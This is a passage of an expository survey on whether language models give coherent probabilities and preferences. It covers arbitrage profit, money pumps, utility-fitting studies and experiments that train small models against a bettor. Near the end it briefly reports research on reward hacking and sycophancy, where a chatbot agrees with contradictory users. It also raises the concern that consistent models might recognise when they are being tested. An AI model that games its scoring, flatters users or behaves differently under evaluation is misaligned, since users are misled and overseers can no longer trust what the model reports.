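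The profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence. In this example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them add up. In general, the answers can be made coherent by moving each one by at most the arbitrage profit, and no smaller limit is enough.

GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, was the most coherent model, with an average profit of 0.002, or a fifth of a cent per dollar. Rounding could account for at most a fortieth of that profit. The model was more coherent than newer ones in the group, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, so its answers were typically about 20 percentage points away from any coherent set.

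Random variation explains little of this. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the profit only modestly. Its contradictions were mostly stable, so a bettor who found one could expect to find it again.

Questions with more logical connections produced more contradictions. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks moving together, a bettor's profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions gives the bettor more chances to profit, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. The profit was still higher when the probabilities in a set had to satisfy an additional sum constraint.

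### Coffee, batteries and separate conversations

Changes to the prompt that should make no difference also made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The researchers added a short note from the person asking, such as a remark about having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes raised the profit, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note in which the person was optimistic about the stock and one in which they gave a gut feeling of 70% but admitted knowing little about forecasting. A forecaster could reasonably treat optimism as weak evidence, but should then adjust all 14 probabilities together.

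Useful information did not always help either. A table showing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent. Telling the model to count those returns itself and start from the resulting proportions made the answers much less coherent, perhaps because it had to recount in every conversation and did not always get the same result. Adding the company's name and a recent headline also raised the profit.

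Asking all 14 questions at once reduced the profit to about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced it, while pairing less closely related events increased it. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give coherent probabilities for these events when it sees them together, but it doesn't when asked about them separately. A bettor can exploit this by opening a separate conversation for each question. Andrews and Sarkar tested these changes on only one model and one kind of forecast.

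### Coherence and accuracy

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The correlation between the models' ranks on coherence and accuracy was 0.91. But their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the least coherent model's arbitrage profit was almost a hundred times that of the most coherent. Some of the models may have seen the actual share prices in training, which would improve their accuracy scores.

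A coherent model can still be wrong. For example, a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would have an arbitrage profit of zero.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether coherence could indicate accuracy before anyone knows how events turn out. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about news events and questions from prediction markets, and checked the answers against ten consistency rules. For example, if a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning the nomination and a 60% chance of winning the election if nominated, it should give her a 30% chance of winning both, the product of the two.

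They also measured inconsistency by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but in a market whose prices move as the bettor trades, so errors near 0 and 1 count for more. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite give a profit of 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1 in total, but give almost six times the profit. If the event's true chance is 89%, its opposite has an 11% chance, eleven times the model's estimate of 1%.

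Consistency with some of these rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, while consistency with others was only weakly correlated with it. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always predicting 50%, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger than it was.

They then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked the model several related questions, worked out how a bettor would trade against the answers, and moved the forecasts to the resulting prices. This improved consistency on the rules the program used but not on rules they had held back, so it was a local patch in the sense used earlier. The forecasts did not become more accurate either, which suggests that coherence and accuracy go together because more capable models have more of both.

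### Preferences that become more orderly with size

The evidence on preferences is more favourable to passive training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 chat models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and listed each pair in both orders to estimate how often a model would choose each outcome.

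They then gave each outcome a utility that varies from one question to the next around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and its variation has standard deviation σ(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ converts the scaled gap into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the closer those choices are to a single ranking with some noise.

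The formula fitted larger models better. Preference cycles also became rarer as models grew. They occurred in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes for the largest models, compared with 25% for an agent that chose at random. The utility that larger models assigned to a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was also closer to its expected utility, which is the average utility of its prizes weighted by their probabilities. Larger models picked the outcome with the highest utility in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire.

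Nobody had trained these models against a money pump, so their coherence seems to have developed without an exploiter. Newer models also show this coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them, although the paper casts doubt on whether these preferences always guide what models do.

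Size did not make every kind of preference more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts up to five years later. The larger the model, the better its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply over the first few months and more slowly after that. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of months until it arrives. To this agent, $150 in thirteen months is worth $10.71 now and $100 in twelve months is worth $7.69, so it prefers the $150. A year later, the $100 is available at once and the $150, still a month away, is worth only $75, so it prefers the $100. If models keep using the same curve as time passes, a trader could sell them the later payment and then buy it back, as with Laibson's impatient consumer.

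### Neutral answers and mixed rankings

Critics question whether the rankings in *Utility Engineering* reflect the models' preferences or the way the researchers asked about them. One of the paper's best-known findings is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries using two rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that had it as the midpoint.

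Either answer could fit a coherent set of preferences, but the two are hard to combine. An agent that is indifferent between one life in Japan and one in the United States, and prefers saving more lives to fewer, should choose ten American lives over one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues had shown that GPT-4o's rankings barely changed when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. But those tests all forced a choice, so they could not detect the effect of a neutral option. The original question is also ambiguous, because it asks which state of the world the model prefers without saying that saving one group means letting the other die.

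Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a model has a single ranking even when the question stays the same. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair in sets of 50 items: jokes to judge for humour, people a runaway car might kill, cities to compare by population and isotopes to compare by half-life. If a model has one ranking with equal noise for every item, and chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule more than chance could explain, even with the wording and order fixed.

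An agent can break the rule with a single ranking and no cycle, because the noise in its utilities may be unequal. Suppose A has an average utility of 1 with a standard deviation of 3, while B and C are almost always worth 0.5 and 0. The agent nearly always chooses B over C, but chooses A over C only 63% of the time. The formula in *Utility Engineering* allows this.

Actual preference cycles are stronger evidence of incoherence. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues explain such cycles by analogy with elections, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each voter has a consistent ranking. A model that learned from millions of authors might likewise switch between several rankings, each consistent. A mixture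 of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture gave nearly all its weight to one ranking, so switching between rankings can't explain every inconsistency they found.

The source of a preference cycle, whether one inconsistent ranking or several consistent ones, makes little difference to an exploiter. If the model's most frequent choices form a cycle among three options, a trader can offer the three swaps in turn, repeating any that the model refuses.

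### The same portfolio twice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separated the economic content of a choice from how the options appear. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. For seven open-weight models, the researchers read the probability of each letter directly from the network. For the other five, they mostly estimated it from repeated answers.

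They tested six axioms, four of which appear here for half of the models. A score of 1 means that a model fully satisfied the axiom:

| Model | Prefers higher return with lower risk | Transitive | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ignores a clearly worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
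| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and preference cycles were uncommon. But when both letters stood for the same portfolio, most models nearly always chose one particular letter. Adding a third portfolio worse than both others also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. Adding the third portfolio usually affects how strongly a model prefers one of the original two, and changes which one it prefers only when the two are close.

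All 12 models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe a portfolio's utility as μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the average return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 25. Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of 0.0031, should choose the second, while Ministral 3, with a β of 0.0114, should choose the first. Both choices are coherent, so a coherent model may not share an investor's attitude to risk.

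The transitivity scores come from averaging each comparison over both orders of the options, as in *Utility Engineering*. This helps to isolate the preference for the portfolios themselves, but a trader can choose the order that suits him. Suppose a model tends to choose option A, and it holds portfolio X, which it likes about as much as Y. The trader offers Y in exchange for X and a cent, listing Y as option A. He then offers to swap back for another cent, listing X as option A. If the model's bias toward option A outweighs the loss of a cent, it accepts both trades and ends up with X again, two cents poorer.

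Whether a money pump would work on these models depends on why they favour one answer letter. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always choosing "A" is a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that option. Their formula fitted the choices much better when they treated such answers as a tie. An indifferent agent has no reason to pay for a swap, so on this view the money pump would fail even if the fee were only a cent. Charging the models a fee would be a simple way to test this, but neither study did so.

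### What the training objective leaves out

Training a model to predict human writing rewards it for learning what people prefer, because many stories and arguments depend on those preferences. This could produce a fairly stable ranking of outcomes without any pressure from exploiters. But the training objective never compares answers across conversations, which is consistent with Dragonevskiy's proof that even a perfect predictor of text can be vulnerable to a Dutch book.

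These models are only approximately passive. After the prediction stage, developers train chat models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. The training examples then depend partly on the model's own behaviour, and developers often include prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. This resembles adversarial training, but it usually aims to make the model safer or more useful, and it wouldn't normally penalise contradictory forecasts made in separate conversations. The studies tested models that had already been through this stage, so they can't show how much of the coherence came from prediction alone. Larger models may also have had better reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to attribute their more orderly preferences to size.

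An experiment by Buchanan and Foster shows how closely the result can depend on what the objective penalizes. They retrained Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose between pairs of portfolios according to their utility formula, with a chosen value of β. In a second version, they added penalties for several failures, including favouring a letter, forming a cycle and reacting to a clearly worse third option:

| Training | Target β | Transitive | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ignores a clearly worse third option |
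|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Utility formula | 0.0045 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.587 |
| Utility formula | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.606 | 0.355 |
| Formula and penalties | 0.0045 | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.800 |
| Formula and penalties | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.948 |

Training on the formula alone taught the model to rank pairs almost perfectly but made it more sensitive to the third option. Part of that increase probably comes from the scoring, which measures changes in odds, because the original model's preferences were so weak that its odds could change little. Adding the penalties then removed much of the sensitivity, although the version with the lower β also had more training data. At the higher β, the model that had learned to ignore the third option formed cycles in five of 120 sets of three portfolios, even though avoiding cycles was part of its training.

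## What happens when a language model is trained against a bettor?

None of the models in those studies were trained against a bettor. Dragonevskiy trained small language models against one, penalizing them whenever the bettor could have made a sure profit from their answers. The models' probabilities became much more coherent, and some of the improvement carried over to claims and bets not used in training. But in some runs, the models became coherent by giving answers that had little to do with the truth.

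### Two authors and one claim

The experiments follow from Dragonevskiy's proof that a perfect predictor of text can still lose money to a bettor. Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. One always says coffee is good for the heart, and the other always denies it. The first writes formally 60% of the time and casually 40%, and the second does the reverse. Out of a thousand texts, 500 are formal, and 300 of those say coffee is good for the heart. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when someone asks formally and 0.4 when they ask casually.

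The model is coherent within each style. Asked formally, it gives the claim a probability of 0.6 and its denial 0.4. But a bettor can sell it a $1 ticket on the claim for 60 cents in a formal conversation, buy the ticket back for 40 cents in a casual one, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. In general, if the two prices are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ measures how closely style goes with opinion, the bettor makes ρ dollars. The experiments count profit per dollar of tickets traded, which is half as much, or 10 cents in this example. Training on more text in the same proportions would not change either price.

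*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a similar account of real models. Different viewpoints dominate different parts of the training text, and a model tends to answer in the voice most common in the current context.

Style is evidence about who is writing, and a good predictor should use it, so one could object that the model has done nothing wrong. Dragonevskiy agrees as far as prediction goes, but a user who asks casually about coffee reveals nothing about coffee by doing so. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital in English and Sydney in Swahili. The language of the question may be evidence about the writer, but it can't change the capital. The requirement of equal prices applies only to wordings that the developer has declared equivalent, so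 the fault is a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need.

That reply seems right to the extent that people use the model for answers rather than imitation. Dragonevskiy goes further, arguing that only a training term that compares contexts can close the gap. This is too strong for claims with known answers, since a developer could train the model to say "Canberra" in each language separately. It is more plausible for claims nobody can settle yet.

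The philosopher Simon Goldstein instead blames the architecture, arguing in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any next-word predictor must give incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. If the training objective is to blame, as Dragonevskiy thinks, training the same network on a different objective should remove most of the incoherence. But a network could come very close to coherence without refuting Goldstein, whose claim is about perfect coherence.

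### Bettors who can combine more claims

Dragonevskiy ranks bettors by how many claims they may combine in one bet. A bettor limited to two can compare a claim with its denial, or two wordings of the same claim. A bettor limited to three can also check conjunctions ("A and B") and transitivity, for example in comparisons of the heights of three mountains.

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7, B a probability of 0.7, and "A and B" a probability of 0.2. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, but all three together are not, because if A and B are each 70% likely, they must both be true at least 40% of the time. Suppose also that each ticket pays $1 if its claim is true. A bettor who can use all three probabilities sells the model one ticket on A and one on B for 70 cents each, and buys one on "A and B" for 20 cents. He takes in $1.20 and owes at most $1 after collecting on his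 own ticket, so he makes at least 20 cents.

A developer can check every bet of a fixed size fairly quickly, but not bets of every size. A practical training method therefore has to limit the size of the bets, and Dragonevskiy predicts that its benefits won't extend to larger ones. A model trained against two-claim bets should become coherent on new two-claim bets but not on three-claim ones.

He also proves a limit on how fast small errors can add up. Suppose a model is certain of a starting claim, and each step in a chain of reasoning lowers its confidence by at most one percentage point more than logic allows. After 20 steps, its probability for the conclusion is still at least 80%. Logic would require 100%, so a bettor who can see the whole chain may find a 20-point error, while one who looks at single steps finds only one-point errors. Dragonevskiy suggests that too much confidence in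 a conclusion would be exploitable as well, but that needs some further constraint, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad.

### A project that failed its first test

Before training any models, Dragonevskiy measured how much a bettor could win from SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). He asked the models about real facts, such as capitals and mountain heights, and about invented people and objects. He used several question formats, including yes-or-no in Russian and true-or-false in English, and read the probabilities from the first word of the answer.

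He had decided to drop the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model. The highest median was 0.024, so the project failed by his rule. He accepted that result for median profit, then looked for cases where a bettor could still do well.

He found two. The first was negation, where the smallest model's probabilities for a claim and its denial were often far from adding up to 1. Asher and Bhar's *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) had predicted Dutch books of this kind from the way language models handle "not". The second was a difference in the probabilities given to the same claim in different formats. A bettor who traded the same claim in Russian and English could make an average of 0.151 per dollar from the smallest Qwen model, 0.021 from the middle one and 0.064 from the largest.

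The 7-billion-parameter model's faults were concentrated in a few subjects. A bettor's median profit from negations and rewordings was zero for claims about capitals and people's ages. It was 0.43 for claims about which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 for claims about which of two rivers is longer, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a two-claim bet. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model contradicts itself most where it doesn't know the answer.

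The bets also exposed mistakes in the experiment. One of the Russian answer letters was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the meaning of some answers, so he had to discard the first run.

Because he found these patterns after the fact, he wrote down new criteria before he began training.

### Coherent in the wrong way

The training loss has three parts:

loss = task loss + λ · profit + μ · (p − t)²

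The task loss rewards correct yes-or-no answers about known facts. The profit is the most that a two-claim bet could earn from the model. The last part is an accuracy penalty, in which p is the model's probability for a claim and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. The weights λ and μ apply to the profit and the accuracy penalty, respectively.

The best bet on two claims is easy to calculate. For a claim and its denial, the profit per dollar of tickets is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. For one claim in two formats, it is half the difference between the two prices. The first bettor was therefore a formula that always gave the best bet of its size without searching.

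Dragonevskiy first left out the accuracy penalty. He trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,000 steps, four times with the bettor and four times on the facts alone. Training with the bettor nearly eliminated contradictions between claims and their denials, and the bettor's median profit fell to 0.003 on claims that were not in the training. But two of the four models trained with the bettor did no better than chance on questions that gave a chain of comparisons and asked what followed from it, while the models trained only on facts got 95% of these right.

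In the failed runs, the model limited the bettor's profit in one of two ways. It either gave every claim a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. One of the successful runs avoided both. The bettor's median profit on negations in that run was 0.006, and the model answered 85.5% of factual questions and 97.5% of chain questions correctly.

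In theory, a model can become coherent without losing accuracy. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always reduces their squared error. For the agent that gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain, moving both to 0.5 lowers the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50 in any weather. But a penalty on the bettor's profit doesn't require the nearest coherent probabilities. Probabilities of 1 for rain and 0 for no rain also leave the bettor with no profit, and on a dry day their total squared error is 2.

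### Adding a penalty for being wrong

The second experiment included the accuracy penalty, with λ at 0.3 and μ at 0.5. It applied only to claims of known truth, since 0.5 is an honest answer about an invented person. Dragonevskiy ran each version ten times and kept the best checkpoint from each run, judged on separate validation questions. Profits are per dollar of tickets:

| | Original model | Trained on facts only | Trained with bettor and accuracy penalty |
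|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and denial, median profit | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Same claim in two formats, mean profit | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity, mean profit (never trained on) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Factual questions correct | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Chain questions correct | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

As the middle column shows, passive training alone taught the model many more facts but, if anything, left it less coherent. Adding the bettor and the accuracy penalty made it far more coherent, with little or no loss of accuracy. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability, one narrowly missed it, and one got clearly worse.

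The bettor had much less effect on the gap between formats than on negation. A mean profit of 0.041 means the model's two prices for the same claim still differed by about 8 percentage points on average, down from 23 with facts alone.

The accuracy penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negation. If the model learns that a claim is true and its denial false, the two probabilities will add up to about 1 even without a bettor. Dragonevskiy tested this by training ten more models with the accuracy penalty and no bettor. The median profit on negation was 0.118, less than half the figure for facts alone, and adding the bettor reduced it by a further factor of about 80. Between formats, the accuracy penalty alone did not help. The mean profit was 0.137, slightly worse than with facts alone, so the whole improvement there came from the bettor.

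### How far the coherence spread

The transitivity bets come closest here to testing general repair, because they combine three claims and the training used only two. Contrary to Dragonevskiy's prediction, all ten runs improved on transitivity compared with training on facts alone, and on average they also beat the original model. He suggests that coherence spreads through the words in the bets, so that a model that has learned to price "higher than" claims consistently in pairs also does better when there are three.

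This is weak evidence of a general improvement. The original model lost only about a third of a cent per dollar on these bets, so there was little to fix. Greater confidence might also explain part of the gain, since a model that answers "yes" to everything with near certainty never violates transitivity. The results for conjunctions, the other three-claim bet, fit the prediction better. In the first experiment, the profit on them was 0.070 with the original model and 0.069 after training against the bettor. Training on facts alone had raised it to 0.118, so training against the bettor may have prevented some damage, but it produced no clear gain.

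Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment with Phi-3.5, a model from a different family with 3.8 billion parameters. The mean profit between formats fell by about half, from 0.125 to 0.061. For negation, the median fell from 0.086 to almost zero, but the mean was still 0.076, down from 0.221. Most claims were now nearly impossible to exploit, while a minority remained very profitable. A real exploiter would look for that minority, so the mean is a better guide than the median to what they could win.

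The new model was also tested on a negation it had never trained on, the Russian for "it is false that" instead of "it is not the case that". The bettor's median profit on the new wording was $0.0052, compared with $0.126 against the version trained on facts alone. That is good transfer, but the profit on the familiar wording was less than $0.00001, so some of what the model learned was evidently specific to that phrase.

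These test questions all came from the same kinds of template as the training questions, whereas Cherry and colleagues asked their volunteers about quite different prizes in a setting without trades. Nobody has yet tested whether a bettor-trained model stays coherent in ordinary conversation or against a new exploiter that designs its own bets.

### A bettor that had to look for its bets

In practice, an exploiter doesn't start out knowing which claims are logically connected, so Dragonevskiy replaced the formula with a small neural network that had to divide its money among eight bets. Four were genuine, and the other four were decoys that paired a claim with the denial of an unrelated one, such as "the Nile is longer than the Rhine" and "it is not the case that Oslo is older than Rome". The two claims in such a pair can both be true or both be false, so their prices can never guarantee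 a profit. The network received the prices and a few surface features, such as negation words and how many words the two claims shared, but no information about which bets were genuine.

By the end of training, the bettor was putting 75% of its money on genuine bets, up from about half. The language model trained against it did about as well as with the formula, with a median profit of zero on negation and a mean of 0.041 between formats. The model answered 83.6% of factual questions correctly. Its score on chain questions was lower and more variable, at 73.5%.

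This partly meets the second condition for exploitation to reform an agent, which is that the exploiter finds the inconsistency. But the network picked from a short list that someone else had written, and word overlap is a strong clue when every question comes from a template. An exploiter reading free text would have to detect on its own that two differently worded answers, perhaps pages apart, can't both be right.

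### Trouble at seven billion parameters

The same settings worked less well on the largest Qwen model. With the bettor, the median profit on negation fell from 0.118 to zero and the profit between formats from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed, getting only 51.3% of factual questions right, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Dragonevskiy then tried halving the weight on the bettor's profit in two runs and raising the weight on accuracy in two others. All four were stable, but two runs of each are too few to show that either change solves the problem.

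He also went back to the untrained models to see why the larger ones had looked so coherent in his first measurements. He scored each probability from 0, for 50%, to 1, for complete certainty that something was true or false. The 7-billion-parameter model scored near 1 on almost everything. Even at the 10th percentile, its score was at least 0.70, which corresponds to being about 95% sure. It was this confident even about invented people and objects. SmolLM3 was much more confident about real things than invented ones, so training a language model doesn't inevitably make it extremely confident.

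Part of the apparent improvement with size was therefore greater confidence, which arbitrage profit can't be used to tell apart from knowledge. Matta, Naphade and Zou avoid this problem in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* by scoring coherence, faithfulness and usefulness separately.

### Correcting the answers without retraining

A developer could leave the model unchanged and correct its answers before anyone sees them. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, propose a "rationality layer" that does this for probabilities and preferences. It samples the model's answers repeatedly and derives coherent probabilities from them. For preferences, it treats the repeated choices as votes. If the majority preferences form a cycle, a voting rule repeatedly splits the options into groups and uses the splits to order the options. Each split is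 chosen so that as many majority preferences as possible are between options in different groups.

Dragonevskiy tried a simpler correction, which moved the original model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. Across 412 claims about the real world, reconciling claims with their denials raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%. Making two paraphrases of a claim agree lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.8%, because it pulled estimates that were already close to chance further from the truth. This is consistent with the theorem about squared error, since a correction can reduce the average error and still move a few answers to the wrong side of 50%. Training against the bettor had improved coherence without this loss of accuracy, though it takes far more computation than adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

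### Penalties for other kinds of inconsistency

Dragonevskiy's bettor targeted only the model's probabilities. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes similar penalties for incoherent preferences, based on theorems that state exactly when a set of choices fits some utility function. None of these penalties requires knowing the right answers.

One penalty applies to inconsistent shopping choices. The shopper described earlier spent $5 a week on coffee and tea, each time passing up the other week's basket at $4. Her choices stop conflicting if a purchase shows a preference only over baskets that cost less than 80% of what she spent, so her consistency score is 0.8 and her penalty is 0.2. A language model would divide budgets among goods at many different prices and incur the same kind of penalty.

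Training against a bettor might not teach current models much if the problems are simple. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on this score, better than people in comparable experiments. But those problems had only two goods, and conflicts are easier to find when there are more goods.

Another penalty tests probabilities and preferences together. The model divides money among tickets that pay out in different circumstances, such as rain or sunshine, as the ticket prices vary. The penalty is zero only if every choice could be explained by a single set of probabilities and a single utility function in which each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. A model might state coherent probabilities and rank prizes consistently but still fail, for example by calling rain likely and then spending as if it were unlikely. Andrews knows of no one who has tried this test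 on language models.

He suggests that a second model could write the test problems, using earlier results to choose the next ones. An exploiter would then replace the fixed set of checks. He has not trained a model this way, and he stresses that the penalties should supplement other training, because a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals.

Andrews also points to evidence that a model can become more coherent without an exploiter. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast real events, and its arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell, although the training didn't target them. Rewarding accurate probabilities favours coherence indirectly, since the most accurate probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. The accuracy penalty in Dragonevskiy's experiment also improved coherence on negation, but it didn't close the gap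 between formats, which shows that the indirect effect can be patchy.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for comparing answers across all kinds of questions. In their example, one user asks a chatbot to confirm that the food additive MSG is safe, another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful, and it agrees with both. Each answer may please the person who gets it, so training that scores answers one at a time can reward the contradiction. They propose scoring related answers together. Training could make consistency a strict requirement, add a penalty for inconsistency like the bettor's profit, or train the model towards a nearby set of consistent answers.

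They expect the problem Dragonevskiy ran into, in which a model avoids contradicting itself by saying very little, and recommend keeping the usual rewards for helpful and specific answers. They also raise the safety concern that the simplest way for a model to be consistent across every situation may be to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it. On balance, they think consistent models would be easier to oversee, because an auditor could compare what a model reports about itself with what it does.

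What a model learns from such training depends on which answers have to match. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as the user's own opinion. This made the models less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* reports on a broader set of methods, with seven kinds of consistency training applied to 108 models that already misbehaved in known ways. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to score it, but it made sycophancy worse.

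## Can an agent avoid exploitation without becoming coherent?

Some of Dragonevskiy's models kept the bettor from exploiting them by giving every claim a probability of 0.5. An agent with inconsistent preferences could instead learn to protect its preferences from exploitation without changing them. It may therefore still violate the axioms of expected utility, even if all five conditions for exploitation to reform an agent hold and training removes every loss that an exploiter can cause.

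### Refusing to trade

The agent from the first money pump prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a cent for each swap. No one can exploit it if it never trades. But suppose it gets 100 offers, of which 97 would each gain it ten cents and three make up the cycle. Refusing them all saves three cents and gives up $9.70.

It could instead refuse to deal with anyone who has run a money pump on it before. Three traders can get around this by splitting the cycle. The first gives it C for A, the second B for C, and the third A for B. Each makes only one ordinary trade, but together they end up with the goods they started with and three extra cents.

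Bets are easier to refuse, because the agent can add them up. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to both rain and no rain, and has just paid 60 cents for a $1 ticket on rain. It can see that paying another 60 cents for the opposite ticket would guarantee a loss. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, agrees with the philosopher Frederic Schick that anyone with a little logical insight would refuse. The agent can now pay at most 40 cents for the second ticket without guaranteeing a loss, which is also the most a coherent bettor who gave rain 0.6 would pay. Keeping to that limit makes its bets coherent, even though its stated probabilities are not. This works only while it remembers the first ticket, so someone who sells it each ticket in a separate conversation can still exploit it.

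### Looking ahead

Foresight stops the simple money pump, because the agent sees where the second trade leads and keeps C. Rabinowicz found that a persistent trader can defeat this defence. The trader visits three times, and if the agent refuses an offer, he repeats it on the next visit. The agent knows this from the start. What it ends up with depends only on how often it trades:

| Trades | Final holding |
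|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C, less 1 cent |
| 2 | B, less 2 cents |
| 3 | A, less 3 cents |

The agent prefers each row to the one above it. On the third visit it will trade whatever it holds, because no more offers are coming. On the second visit it knows this, so it trades then too, which leaves it one row further down the table at the end. On the first visit, accepting leads to A less three cents and refusing leads to B less two cents, so it accepts. It ends up with A, three cents poorer, even though it foresaw every step. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with any number of visits, as long as the payments are too small to reverse the agent's preferences.

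Some philosophers object to reasoning backwards in this way. The agent has to assume that it would choose rationally later on, even after a choice that no rational agent would have made. Gustafsson gets round the objection with a pump in which the agent pays at once. It holds A, and the trader makes up to three offers:

1. Pay a cent and keep A, and the trader leaves.
2. If the agent refuses, it can swap A for B, and the trader leaves.
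3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C or keep A.

The agent would take C at the third offer, so it would take B at the second, because it prefers B to C. It therefore pays the cent at the first offer, because it prefers A less a cent to B, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. No offers follow the payment, so the agent never has to trust its own judgment after a mistake. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the start.

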